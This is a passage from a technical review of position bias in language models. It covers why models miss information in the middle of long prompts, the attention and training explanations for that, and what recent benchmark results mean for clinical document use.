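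Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the entire prompt, including any documents. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 and significantly reduced it in none. The largest gains came on list tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21 to 97 per cent. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gains did not come from length alone. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, most of the benefit disappeared, with 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. The researchers suggest that models often restate the request as they reason, which already provides some of the benefit of repetition.

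Developers have adopted a version of the idea. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting instructions before and after a long set of documents, or before the documents if the instructions appear only once. Repeating the instructions adds a few dozen tokens. Repeating the documents as well would halve the number that fit, so the 128,000-token window that held 21 average CareMedEval articles would hold 10.

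### More retrieved passages, little more accuracy

Liu and colleagues ran a final experiment closer to ordinary use, where nobody can guarantee that exactly one passage contains the answer. The search program returned between 5 and 50 passages, and the model received all of them. Some sets contained several passages with an accepted answer, and others had none.

Going from 20 passages to 50 raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo by about 1.5 points and that of Claude-1.3 by about 1. Each passage took about 147 tokens, so the increase added about 4,400 tokens per question. As more passages were retrieved, the share of questions for which the search had found an answer kept rising long after the models' accuracy had levelled off, so the models were failing to use some of the answers they received. The experiment doesn't show that the position of the answers caused this, because each additional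 passage also made the prompt longer and added a possible distractor. The researchers suggested moving the most relevant passages closer to the start or retrieving fewer passages.

### From Wikipedia passages to clinical papers

The main experiment changed only the order of the passages, so it gives strong evidence that position alone can affect accuracy. Liu and colleagues argued that anyone who claims a model uses long prompts reliably should show that its accuracy differs very little between the best and worst positions. The exact shape of the curve is less certain because they tested only five positions with 20 passages and three with 10.

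Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, tested the missing positions for prompts of 5 and 10 passages and found that not every model produces a U-shaped accuracy curve. With five passages and hard distractors, Llama 2 did about 12 per cent worse when the gold document came last than when it came first, while Mixtral did about 7 per cent better. On questions that require combining facts, Llama 2 did best in the middle. Liu and colleagues had found that the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 favoured the end of a 20-passage prompt. The two teams used different prompts, passages and scoring, any of which might explain the reversal. Behera and colleagues also found that, on a sample of 200 questions, a different prompt template cut one transformer's advantage for the start over the middle from 7 points to half a point.

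The prompts were also short by clinical standards. Twenty passages averaged 2,946 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo and thirty averaged 4,419, both less than the 5,675 tokens of the average CareMedEval article. Even the 300 random pairs, at 14,929 tokens, were shorter than three such articles. Liu and colleagues describe passages of at most 100 tokens, but the notes accompanying the code for *Lost in the Middle* give a length of about 100 words, which fits the passage counts better. In a set of full papers, a gold document would itself be thousands of tokens long. The sentence that matters could be anywhere in it, so placing that paper first would not necessarily put its results near the start of the prompt.

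Each question in the main experiment could also be answered from one passage, often with just a name or a date. A reviewer comparing survival across 20 trials needs something from every paper, so some of the evidence will be in the middle whatever the order. Testing this means checking whether the model finds each trial's result, and whether the results it misses depend on where their papers appear in the prompt.

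## Why a transformer favours some positions

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, followed by a second step that processes every token separately. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) points out that the second step cannot favour a position, because it does the same calculation wherever a token sits. If moving a document changes the answer, the difference must come from attention.

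Attention depends on position through the causal mask, which restricts the tokens each token can draw on, and the position encoding, which represents where tokens are or how far apart they are. Recent theories also include the residual connection, which carries a token's own content from one layer to the next and so limits how far attention can change that content.

### The causal mask

A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Developers use it because these models learn by predicting the next token, and a model that had access to later tokens would copy the answer. The mask makes positions unequal because the earlier a token appears, the more tokens can draw on it.

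Suppose a prompt has four tokens and each divides its attention equally among the tokens it can reach. After one layer, token 4 holds a quarter of each token's content. Token 3 holds a third each of tokens 1, 2 and 3, token 2 is half token 1 and half itself, and token 1 is unchanged. In the second layer, token 4 again averages all four, but three of them are now mixtures that contain token 1. The share of token 4's content that comes from token 1 is therefore

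(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52

The same sum gives 0.27 for token 2, 0.15 for token 3 and 0.06 for token 4 itself. More than half of the final content therefore comes from token 1, even though no layer gives it extra weight. This effect is called primacy, and it grows with the number of layers. After a third layer, token 1's share is 0.72.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends the calculation to long prompts. With *H* layers of equal attention, the influence of a token that lies a fraction *x* of the way through the prompt is

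[ln(1/x)]^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

A token 1 per cent of the way into the context has about 7 times the influence of one at the midpoint with two layers, and about 290 times with four.

Real attention is far from equal, so the question is whether primacy survives when the weights vary. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that under certain assumptions it does. As layers are added, the share of every token's content that comes from token 1 approaches 100 per cent, whatever the text says. After t + 1 layers, the share from any later token *j* is at most

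C × [1 − (j − 1)ε]^t

where *C* is a constant below 1 and ε is a floor under the attention weights. The formula for attention weights never gives exactly zero, so each token takes at least ε of its new content from every earlier token. Token 1 can draw only on itself and never takes anything back. Content from later tokens therefore loses ground at every layer.

The proof assumes limits on the numbers the model uses to calculate attention scores, because otherwise ε could shrink to nothing. It also assumes that the content does not grow without bound from layer to layer. The network it describes has only attention and no residual connections, and token 1 takes over completely only at infinite depth. In a trained model that gives most tokens almost no attention most of the time, ε may be so small that a few dozen layers do not bring the model close to that limit.

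The theorem helps explain why many models give heavy attention to the first token even when it means little, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. When each token can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance before it, the sink still forms at the start of the whole text rather than at the start of each token's own window. When all tokens can attend to a shared opening passage, sinks form throughout that passage. Wu and colleagues proved versions of their theorem for both designs, and in each the content converges on the positions where the sinks form.

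They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight, with the match equally likely to be in any position. The deeper networks favoured early items more strongly. The difference between the middle and the end was much smaller, so the mask can explain the left side of the U-shaped accuracy curve but not the right.

### Where recency could come from

Position encodings can work against primacy. ALiBi, a simple encoding, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. With the penalty Wu and colleagues used, each extra step of distance cuts the weight by about 55 per cent before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, is more common in current open models. It rotates the lists of numbers that represent tokens by an angle that depends on position, so that the score for two tokens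 depends on how far apart they are. Wu and colleagues show that if the model relies mainly on the slowest rotations, RoPE also weakens links between distant tokens, but much more gradually than ALiBi does.

Even when every layer favours nearby tokens, the last token may not receive the most weight overall. If each step of distance halves the weight in the four-token example, the shares after two layers are 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.28. Distant tokens lose weight in each layer, but their information can reach the end by many more routes. According to Wu and colleagues, the two effects balance at a distance of roughly t / (e^m − 1) tokens, where *t* is the number of layers and *m* is the strength of the distance penalty. With 24 layers and their value of 0.8 for *m*, the weight would peak about 19 tokens before the end of the prompt, with no separate rise at the start.

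Residual connections can help favour both the start and the end of the context. Each layer adds the output of attention to a token's existing content, so part of that content carries forward unchanged. Suppose half of each token's content carries forward and the other half comes from equal attention to itself and all earlier tokens. After two layers, token 4 draws 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39 of its content from tokens 1 to 4 respectively, a U-shaped pattern.

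The table extends the example to ten layers.

| Layers | Links between tokens | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Equal attention | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | Equal attention | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Weight halves with each step | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 2 | Half carried forward | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
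| 10 | Half carried forward | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | Nine-tenths carried forward | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

When residual connections carry half of the signal forward, the U-shape disappears by the tenth layer and token 1 dominates again, but the U-shape survives when they carry nine-tenths forward. The result depends on how much mixing attention does across all the layers, which is the central idea of *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that later tokens keep some influence if the total amount of mixing stays finite as layers are added, and that token 1 dominates if the total grows without limit, as in the theorem without residual connections.

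To test the theory, they measured how much attention contributed at each layer of ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, and used this to predict how much each position would influence the next token. They then measured that influence directly by checking how strongly the model's prediction responded to tiny changes in the numbers representing each input token. Their error score is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, expressed as a fraction of the prompt's length.

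Across the ten models and three collections of text, the average error was 0.62 for a prediction that ignored residual connections and 0.60 for one that assumed half of the content always carries forward. Using the measured amounts carried forward reduced the average error to 0.09. Most of these prompts had only 256 tokens, but at 2,048 tokens the errors were still between 0.04 and 0.16. For the five models that use ALiBi, the prediction calculated attention weights from only the mask and the distance penalty, without using the text.

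A good fit could be a coincidence, so Herasimchyk and colleagues also made the output of attention 20 per cent weaker or stronger at every layer in six of the models and predicted how influence at each end of the prompt would shift. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, although four of the measured shifts were too small to rule out chance. This is better evidence than the fit alone that the balance between attention and residual connections helps shape the curve.

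None of these components makes a U inevitable, since a model that learns to attend to the middle can use it. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example with a causal mask and a residual path in which the last token attends almost entirely to the middle one. The tokens' influences are then 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, the opposite of a U. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) likewise conclude that neither the mask nor the residual path forces a U on its own.

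### Before training

If the architecture causes the bias, an untrained model should show some sign of it. An untrained model has random weights, so its attention scores are unrelated to the text and its attention is spread nearly equally across the available tokens. It is therefore close to the four-token example with residual connections.

Chowdhury measured the influence of each of 2,048 positions in an untrained 24-layer model with the Qwen2-0.5B architecture. The curve was U-shaped and had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theoretical curve. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. Two untrained GPT-2 models, which use a different kind of position encoding, also had U-shaped curves.

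The U-shape in influence therefore exists before training, when a model cannot show a U-shape in accuracy because it answers nothing correctly at any position. Chowdhury does not claim that influence directly measures how well a model retrieves information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two to future work.

The rise at the right end of the untrained curve is also too narrow to explain the 2023 results. Herasimchyk and colleagues note that, with equal attention, it covers only the last token. Liu and colleagues' prompts put the question after all the passages, so a boost to the last token would not have reached the twentieth passage.

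Training widens the rise in influence near the end of the input. In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, the last 10 to 15 per cent of tokens had high influence. In a prompt with twenty passages, the same share would cover the question and roughly the last two passages. Training also produced sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, but influence in the middle stayed low. The ratio of highest to lowest influence rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 afterwards.

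Chowdhury proposes that the training signal reaches the middle only weakly, for the same reason that the middle has little influence on the output. The model would then learn to use the ends first. Over 100 training steps, the middle did fall further behind the end, but 100 steps is a tiny fraction of normal training. The models in these experiments were also very small by current standards.

In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, both RoPE and a distance penalty reduced primacy, so Chowdhury's conclusion that work on RoPE treats only a symptom is too strong. RoPE has no effect on average when the numbers it rotates are random, but training gives those numbers a structure.

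### What training rewards

A rival account attributes the U-shape to the tasks a model has to perform. Some text depends on details from anywhere in a document, while much other text depends mostly on the last few sentences. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that a model learns the U-shape when it has to handle both kinds of text.

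Researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. The tasks used lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to repeat only the last one to seven items, so late items were tested more often.

Models trained only on free recall repeated the lists almost perfectly, and showed primacy in that they usually began with the first item. Models trained on running span showed recency. When the researchers trained the GPT-2 models on both tasks together, accuracy across the full list became U-shaped. The training data had never favoured the start of the list, so the higher accuracy there must have had another cause.

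Salvatore and colleagues tested whether the architecture contributes to primacy, the tendency to remember the start of a list best. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text strictly from left to right, on free recall, and it showed primacy. T5, an encoder-decoder model with no causal mask over the list, showed none and was about equally likely to begin recall at any position. They concluded that primacy needs both a demand to remember the whole list and a design that processes text in order. T5 also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive but not decisive.

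They also disrupted the layers that contained strong attention sinks. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shape disappeared and recall fell across the list, most of all near the start. Running span barely changed. This suggests that the sinks help those models use the early part of a list, and that the models use the most recent items in some other way.

The Llama model's results count against any claim that the architecture makes poor recall of the middle inevitable. The model has a causal mask and residual connections and was trained on the same combined task, yet it recalled items almost perfectly at every position. The only hint of the same preference there was that it tended to start recall from either end of the list. On a second task, in which models had to continue a sequence taken from the list, its accuracy curve was U-shaped but much shallower than GPT-2's.

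### Telling the two accounts apart

The cleanest way to separate the effects of architecture and training data would be to train the same architecture on datasets that put answers in different places, and different architectures on the same dataset. If architecture alone caused the U-shaped curve, the curve would remain when answers were spread evenly through the training text. If training data alone caused it, every architecture would come to favour the positions where answers were most common in its data.

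Wu and colleagues ran a small version of this test with two-layer networks and eight items. The U appeared only when the training data put some answers first and the rest last, not when answers were spread evenly or were always at the start, in the middle or at the end. With a position encoding, the networks learned to favour the positions where the training data put the answers, even without a causal mask. With a mask and no encoding, they could learn to favour the start but not the end.

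In these networks, the training data determined whether a U-shaped position bias appeared, within the limits the architecture set on which preferences the model could learn. However, the networks had only two attention layers and no residual connections, making them much simpler than a commercial model. Wu and colleagues also leave open whether ordinary writing puts useful information at its beginning and end often enough to produce the same bias.

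*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) sets up a similar test for models that search text. It trains eight pretrained models of different designs on search data in which the position of the relevant text varies. Before that training, the encoders mildly favour the start of a text and the decoders favour the end. If the models' biases all came to match the search data, no single feature of their architecture could be the cause of those biases.

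Training can also change the effect in a large model whose architecture stays the same. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) describes needle tests on Hunyuan-A13B at several stages of extra training on long texts. At first, the model assigned an especially low probability to the right answer when the needle was 30 to 80 per cent of the way through a text of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. That weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

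The theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted MPT-30B's influence curve almost exactly, with an average error below 0.03. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, instruction tuning more than halved the model's accuracy gap between positions. Such tuning leaves the mask, the position encoding and the residual connections in place, so these alone cannot determine how much accuracy the model loses.

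Models without a causal mask over the prompt give mixed results. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion model that produces text by filling in blanks over several passes and lets every token draw on every other. The model answered perfectly at every position up to 4,000 tokens, twice its training length. From 8,000 tokens upward, accuracy was higher near the response and did not recover at the start. The mask account would predict this lack of recovery in a model without a causal mask. The test used only 30 examples per position. Flan-UL2's encoder also has no causal mask, yet the model showed a U-shaped curve on prompts beyond its training length, so a causal mask is evidently not the only possible source of primacy.

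Both accounts can be true, and both research groups nearly say so. Salvatore and colleagues attribute primacy partly to the causal mask, and Wu and colleagues attribute the U-shaped pattern partly to training data. Most plausibly, the architecture makes the middle of the context harder to use from the outset, and training determines how much of that disadvantage remains. No experiment has yet measured how much each contributes in a large commercial model.

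### Correcting the attention weights

The theories describe how much influence each position has, but clinicians care about whether the answers are correct. Before most of this work, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tested whether uneven attention causes wrong answers. They used the same Google-search questions as Liu and colleagues and two open 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Tulu.

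They first examined questions that Vicuna got wrong when the gold document was tenth of twenty. On average, documents near the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle. The pattern remained when the researchers shuffled the documents, so it did not depend on their content. In 74 per cent of these cases, the document that most resembled the model's answer was in the half that received more attention. This is only a correlation, and something else might lead a model both to attend more to a document and to use it.

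To separate position from relevance, Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the two simply add up:

attention to a document at position k = relevance + bias(k) + noise

Researchers placed the same meaningless dummy document at each position and recorded how much attention it received. Its relevance never changes, so any variation in attention must come from the position bias. Subtracting the dummy's attention from a real document's attention at the same position gives an estimate of the real document's relevance, up to a constant.

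When the gold document was in the middle of twenty, Vicuna's raw attention ranked it among the top three only 21 per cent of the time, not far above the 15 per cent expected by chance. The subtraction raised this to 68 per cent. The raw attention had often contained a signal of the document's relevance, but the effect of position had hidden it.

The researchers then rescaled the attention weights while the model was answering, so that each document's share depended on its estimated relevance. They kept the total attention on the documents the same and changed only the last 16 of the 32 layers, because changing earlier layers could make the output unstable. The table shows percentage accuracy with twenty documents before and after the correction. The second set of questions is about fictional people, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

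| Questions | Model | Gold 1st | Gold 10th | Gold 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | Vicuna | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Google searches | Tulu | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Fictional people | Vicuna | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Fictional people | Tulu | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Accuracy in the middle rose in every case, by 8 to 15 points with twenty documents and by 5 to 8 points with ten. Because the researchers changed the attention weights but not the prompt, this result is much stronger evidence of causation than the U-shaped attention curve. The method needs an extra run of the model for each document position, which would be slow for a long list of papers.

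After the correction, the models' performance still depended on position. Vicuna's position gap fell from about 25 points to 15 on the search questions, partly because the model's score with the gold document first dropped by more than 5 points. On the questions about fictional people, the gap rose slightly, from 16.6 to 17.6 points. Either the estimate of the bias was imperfect, or some of the loss arises in the layers the researchers did not adjust or outside attention.

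Some of the gain may also have had little to do with position, because the rescaling concentrates attention on the documents that seem most relevant, which could help wherever the gold document sits. Tulu gained 15 points on the search questions even when the gold document was last, a position that the U-shaped attention curve already favours. A useful control would concentrate attention just as sharply without first subtracting the bias.

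Hsieh and colleagues did not determine what causes the bias, but they named the training text, the architecture and the training process as possible causes. Because they corrected models that had already been trained, their experiment could show that uneven attention reduces accuracy but not how the attention became uneven.

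## How large the middle effect is in recent models

In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the gold document moved from first place to tenth of twenty. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar experiment on eight recent models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to GPT-5.2, a predecessor of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. In English, the largest position gap was 6.8 points, and six of the eight models had gaps of less than 3.

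### The twenty-document test, repeated

Li and colleagues used the same layout as Liu and colleagues, with 20 documents and five positions for the gold document. Li's team sampled 500 questions in each of four languages from MLQA, a multilingual set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages, and asked each question once with the gold document in each position. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

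The table shows the position gaps in percentage points, with thinking mode off. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
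| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. Their figures support this mainly for the smallest models, where the mean gap halves between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Above 8 billion, size makes little difference. DeepSeek-V4 has the same mean gap as Qwen3-8B despite having 200 times as many parameters. GPT-5.2 does better than either, but it differs from them in many ways besides size.

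The test was also easier than the original. Li and colleagues picked distractors at random from the rest of the dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues used search results. With random distractors, a question about a physicist might come with passages about a river and a football club, so the document containing the answer stands out. The larger models may also have learned some of the answers from Wikipedia during training, and a question that a model can answer from memory is a poor test of whether position matters.

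Li and colleagues describe most of the curves as U-shaped, but the gaps are small enough that some of the dip could be chance.

### Why an unbiased model still has a gap

The position gap is the best score minus the worst, so it can never be negative. Even if position has no effect, chance differences between the scores can produce a gap above zero, just as the highest and lowest of five dice will nearly always differ.

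Suppose a model's true accuracy is *p* at every position, and researchers test each position with a separate sample of *n* questions. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a model is equally accurate at every position, the expected difference between its highest and lowest measured accuracy is about 2.3 standard errors for five positions and 3.1 for ten. At 80 per cent accuracy with 500 questions per position, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the expected gap is about 4.2 points with five positions and 5.5 with ten. Testing more positions therefore raises the reported gap even if the model stays the same.

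Li and colleagues reduced this noise by using the same 500 questions at every position. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, accuracy falls equally at all five positions and the gap does not change. Only questions that the model answers correctly at some positions and incorrectly at others can create a gap.

For example, a model might always get 350 of the questions right and 50 wrong, and have an even chance on each of the other 100 at every position. Its accuracy would still be 80 per cent, but the standard error that matters for the gap would be 1 point instead of 1.8, and the expected gap would be 2.3 points. With only 50 unstable questions, the expected gap would be 1.6 points.

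A model with no position bias could therefore show a gap of about 2 to 3 points if roughly a fifth of its answers were unstable. GPT-5.2's English gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. That gap alone doesn't show whether the model has a small position effect.

Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 6.8 points is harder to attribute to chance. With 100 unstable questions, an unbiased model would have a gap of 3.9 points or more only one time in twenty. With 200, that threshold would rise to 5.5 points. The two DeepSeek models also pass that threshold in Arabic. One or two of the 32 gaps in the table would probably pass it by chance, but a hospital that works in Arabic should not assume that English results apply.

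The shape of the curves is further evidence that the effect is real. If position made no difference, a model would score higher at both the first and last positions than at all three middle positions only one time in ten. Most of the models showed this U-shape, which would be a surprising coincidence, although they answered the same questions and so were not fully independent tests. Most likely, the dip is real in several of the larger models but smaller than the published gap, perhaps a point or two in English.

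Researchers can avoid the upward bias by choosing a comparison in advance, such as first place against tenth, and checking question by question which answers change. Chance is then equally likely to shrink or enlarge the difference. Behera and colleagues recommend this paired analysis, along with fixed distractors, the full position curve and more than one prompt layout. If a fifth of answers were unstable, a study would need about 2,000 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 2-point difference. Liu and colleagues used more than that number, while Li and colleagues used a quarter of it.

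### What thinking mode changes

When Li and colleagues turned on thinking mode in the two DeepSeek models, accuracy became more even across positions. They conclude that thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias", which is a strong claim to base on two models from one developer. Without thinking mode, those models had gaps of only 2.1 and 2.7 points in English, so there was little bias to remove. The researchers also plotted the thinking-mode results without giving the gaps, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement could be due to chance.

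To find out why thinking helped, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score from 0 to 5 on each question, with one point for each position at which it answered correctly. Thinking mode raised the score on 65 questions. In about 25 of these, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In about 18 others, it had cited some documents but missed the most relevant one. The researchers found no clear reason for the remaining 22.

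If this analysis is right, thinking mode helps a model judge between documents, which would be useful wherever the gold document sits. However, random distractors conflicted with the gold document surprisingly often. The analysis also leaves out any questions on which thinking mode did worse, so it cannot measure the net benefit.

Li and colleagues ran a larger test of whether reasoning reduces position bias, using multiple-choice questions. They moved the correct option from A to D across about 14,000 English questions, enough that chance alone would produce only very small gaps. They then added an instruction to think step by step, which usually produces much shorter reasoning than thinking mode does. The gap shrank for six of the eight models, including Qwen3-235B, where it fell from 12.1 points to 2.7. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. When the prompt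 also included five worked examples, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.2's gap from 2.2 to 8.1.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found the opposite of the usual benefit.

In that 2026 paper, four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters made choices that revealed their attitude to risk. When the models explained their reasoning first, all four showed a stronger preference for options in certain places in the list, and in one model the preference reversed. Choosing between listed options differs from finding a fact in a long prompt, but the result is a reason to test thinking mode on the task at hand before relying on it.

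### How full the window is

Twenty Wikipedia passages fill little of a modern context window. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested whether the curve changes as the window fills. They used six open models, two each with windows of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and varied the prompt's length from 6 to 100 per cent of the window.

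The researchers used 400 small problems. In one, the text states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. A retrieval question asks about a stated fact, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julie. A reasoning question requires combining the two facts to work out whether Samantha is younger than Julian. The researchers placed the text at the start, middle or end of irrelevant material and calculated the strength of the lost-in-the-middle effect as

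(accuracy at start − accuracy in middle) + (accuracy at end − accuracy in middle)

They counted the strength as zero unless the middle was worse than both ends.

On average, the effect peaked when the prompt filled about 25 per cent of the window for reasoning questions and 38 per cent for retrieval questions. Once the prompt filled more than half the window, the accuracy advantage at the start fell steeply, while accuracy at the end held up. On retrieval questions, accuracy at the start fell below accuracy in the middle. Accuracy then rose toward the end of the prompt instead of following a U-shaped curve.

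This measure of strength is also biased upward, because it counts chance dips in the middle but ignores chance bumps. With 100 questions per position and 80 per cent accuracy, a model unaffected by position could have an expected strength of up to 3.4 points. This bias cannot explain why the effect grew and then faded as prompts got longer. The researchers also measured the advantages of the start and the end separately, with measures that could be negative, and found the same shift.

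Within a single model, a fuller window also means a longer prompt, so either could explain the change in the curve. Comparing models helps separate the two. The curves changed in similar ways across models, even though half of the smallest window is 4,000 tokens and half of the largest is 64,000. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have seen mostly short texts in training, or that short texts more often have useful information at both ends. They found a similar pattern with 100 questions about obscure facts, for which the model needed one particular Wikipedia page.

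None of these models had a million-token window. If the pattern carries over to models that do, the papers in which a model is most likely to miss information would depend on the size of its window. Twenty average CareMedEval articles total 113,500 tokens, which would fill 89 per cent of a 128,000-token window. A model with that window would be most likely to miss information in the first papers. The same articles would fill only 11 per cent of a million-token window, and the model would be most likely to miss information in the middle papers.

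An older benchmark, *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), fits this account. Its distractors were passages that a search program had retrieved for the question, and the gold passage appeared at six evenly spaced depths. With prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long prompts, they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. Many of the models had context windows of about 128,000 tokens, which the longest prompts nearly filled.

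Veseli and colleagues also used their paired questions to test whether position affects finding a fact or reasoning about it. When a model got the retrieval question right, it answered the matching reasoning question correctly 72 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When it got the retrieval question wrong, the figure was 35 to 52 per cent, no better than guessing yes or no. Position made much less difference to reasoning when retrieval had succeeded, so most of the loss in these tests probably came from failing to find the fact.

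### Several facts, spread apart

Many clinical questions depend on more than one entry in a record. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LongPiBench, a benchmark in which each question has about ten relevant pieces of information. The researchers tested nine models with prompts of about 32,000 tokens. In one task, the model had to list everyone in a long table who was from a given country.

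The researchers first kept the ten matching rows together and moved them through 16 segments of the prompt, from start to end. They then varied the spacing, from adjacent rows to rows spread evenly across the prompt. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of matching rows each one found.

| Model | Together, worst segment | Together, best segment | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
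| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku | 91.5 | 99.5 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88 | 99 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5 | 100 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 99.5 | 42.5 |

For the first five models, spacing mattered much more than location. All five found every row when the rows were adjacent, but missed 17 to 36 per cent when the rows were spread evenly. The smallest model was the only one whose accuracy fell as much from a bad location as from spacing. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family, found at least 80.5 per cent of the rows in every segment, but only 63 per cent when they were spread out.

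Much of the loss that Tian and colleagues attribute to distance may come from separating the rows at all. Moving matching rows from adjacent positions to about 240 tokens apart, the smallest separation they tested, cut Claude Haiku's score from 100 to 74 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 95 to 39. Increasing the spacing to about 3,600 tokens lowered Claude Haiku's score by another 10 points but did not lower Qwen2.5-7B's. The adjacent condition may be unusually easy, because a model that finds one matching row can simply copy its neighbours.

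Spacing also lowered scores more on some tasks than on others. The three commercial models lost less than 4 points at the widest spacing when they had to pick out ten useful Wikipedia passages. Each score in the table task is based on at most 20 examples, so small differences between models mean little, but the large drops appeared in every model.

A request to list every raised potassium result over five years could resemble either condition. If the results are in one laboratory table sorted by test, they are close together. If they are scattered through progress notes, the model has to find each one separately, and a list with only 8 of 10 results may look complete.

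Distance may matter more when a model has to connect two facts, such as the start of a new drug and a rash that appears months later. *Lost in the Distance* describes tests of this kind of task on models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding irrelevant text before or after the two facts had little effect, but accuracy fell sharply as more was added between them.

### Where the request sits

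The strong LongPiBench results for rows kept together depended partly on putting the request both before and after the table. When the researchers put it only at the end, GPT-4o-mini's score in its worst segment fell from 96 to 36 per cent. This agrees with the 2023 finding that repeating the question greatly helps with exact lookups. A model may therefore seem insensitive to position in one prompt layout and highly sensitive in another.

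Some recent models do badly when the request itself is in the middle of the context. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models by placing each school maths problem in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of filler that included worked solutions. Kimi K2.5 solved 40 per cent of the problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22 per cent and a Qwen model 4 per cent. When the problem was repeated at the end, all nine models tested scored within 4 percentage points of their scores with the problem only at the end.

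Each condition had only 50 problems, but drops this large are well beyond chance. They do not show that the models would miss a fact in the same place, since a model may process a buried problem without identifying it as the one to solve. A question could easily end up buried in practice, for instance when a clinician pastes in some notes, types a question and then pastes more notes below it.

### Short passages among similar ones

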